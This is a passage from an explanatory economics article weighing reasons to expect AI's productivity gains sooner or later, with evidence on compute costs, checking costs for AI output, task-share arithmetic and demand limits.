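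Share prices have begun to reflect these doubts. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). That is far less than the 58 per cent median fall in the busts that Gildea counted, or the falls at Corning and Ciena, but the size of those two companies' falls was not clear two months into the telecoms crash either.

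Firms that use AI could gain even if the companies building it don't. Profits per unit of output at American companies outside finance rose by 18.7 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may be part of the reason, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not break the figures down by cause.

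### Reasons to expect a shorter wait

People reach AI over the fibre, phones and rented servers left by earlier build-outs, so they don't have to wait for a new network. Peng blamed part of the delayed payoff from computers on expensive equipment and on networks with too few members, and neither much hinders someone signing up for a chatbot.

The cost of running AI is also falling unusually fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient each year, which cuts the computing needed for the same work by two thirds. Electricity prices fell by 10 per cent a year at their fastest. Prices for AI buyers haven't fallen as steadily, because memory chips and software have become more expensive and firms often switch to larger models that use more computing. Soto and colleagues add that firms also face a second cost, fitting AI into their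 own systems, which is expensive and hard to measure.

AI may lower that second cost too. About two thirds of the $1.70 that Peng added to each dollar of computer hardware went on software and databases, and AI agents are now good at writing software. If they halved the cost of software and databases, the $1.70 would fall to about $1.13. Neither the dynamo nor the personal computer could help redesign the factory or office around it in this way.

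AI capabilities are improving fast enough to change the calculation within a budget year. METR estimates that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 27 hours to 40, a full working week, in about two months. Carollo and colleagues also think AI is already speeding up research in general, and cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Faster research would bring forward the further inventions that a general purpose technology depends on.

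### Reasons to expect a longer wait or a smaller gain

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that checking AI's work will use up much of the time it saves. A spreadsheet can contain bad data, but its arithmetic is reliable, whereas an AI model can produce a plausible legal argument that cites cases that never existed. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, which opposing lawyers found.

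Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a legal motion. If AI drafts it in minutes and the lawyer spends four hours checking it, the firm saves about six hours. A better model might make half as many mistakes, but the lawyer would still have to read the whole draft because nobody knows in advance where the remaining mistakes are. The number of mistakes can therefore fall a lot before checking takes less time.

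Frey supports the argument with two experiments. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers, whose answers were fairly easy to evaluate, by about 14 per cent. Experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19 per cent slower with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. The programmers used tools from early 2025, when models could handle tasks of about an hour, so this result is poor evidence about today's agents. Computers can also do much of the checking in software by running tests.

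The argument is stronger in law, medicine and finance, where a person has to take responsibility for the result. How much AI saves there depends on when courts, regulators and insurers will accept work that no human has read in full. Frey expects them to move more slowly than the technology. He also worries that firms will hire fewer juniors and so run out of people who can check the work. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is slowing the hiring of young workers.

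Economists also disagree about how many tasks AI will change. In 2024 the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu wrote, based on what models could do then, that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that Brynjolfsson expects massive gains. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI affects 5 per cent of tasks and saves 15 per cent on each, total costs fall by 0.75 per cent. If it affects 40 per cent of tasks and saves 30 per cent, they fall by 12 per cent. Models can do far more now than in 2024, so the larger figures have become more plausible, but only for tasks that firms hand over to AI.

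In an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle argues that growth depends on what people want as well as on what technology can do. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Yet electricity generation now makes up only about 2 per cent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 per cent. Both are essential but no longer drive growth, and Coyle expects the same of AI.

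Suppose people spend $30 of every $100 on things that AI can do, and AI cuts the cost of those things by 90 per cent. They can now buy the same goods for $73, which frees $27 for other things. The things AI can do make up only about 4 per cent of that $73, so another cut of 90 per cent frees less than $3. The first cut would raise living standards by more than a third, and the second by about 4 per cent.

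Coyle's argument therefore implies a limit on how long AI can drive growth more than on the size of the gain. Spread over ten years, the first improvement would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth, three times as much as computers added in the late 1990s. The limit would also matter less if people wanted much more of what AI produces as it got cheaper, or if AI helped invent things they don't yet know they want. Coyle accepts that AI's potential for discovery is immense.

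Of the obstacles to AI's gains, the slow redesign of work best matches the earlier cases. If a company takes ten weeks to release a product and its programmers write code for two of them, AI that halves the coding time saves one week. To save more, the company has to change how it plans, tests and approves its products. Established firms have the most to change, as the early losses at older factories in McElheran and colleagues' study suggest. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, much as Japan's small workshops went straight to electric motors. Part of the gain may therefore not show up in national figures until new firms have grown large enough to affect them.
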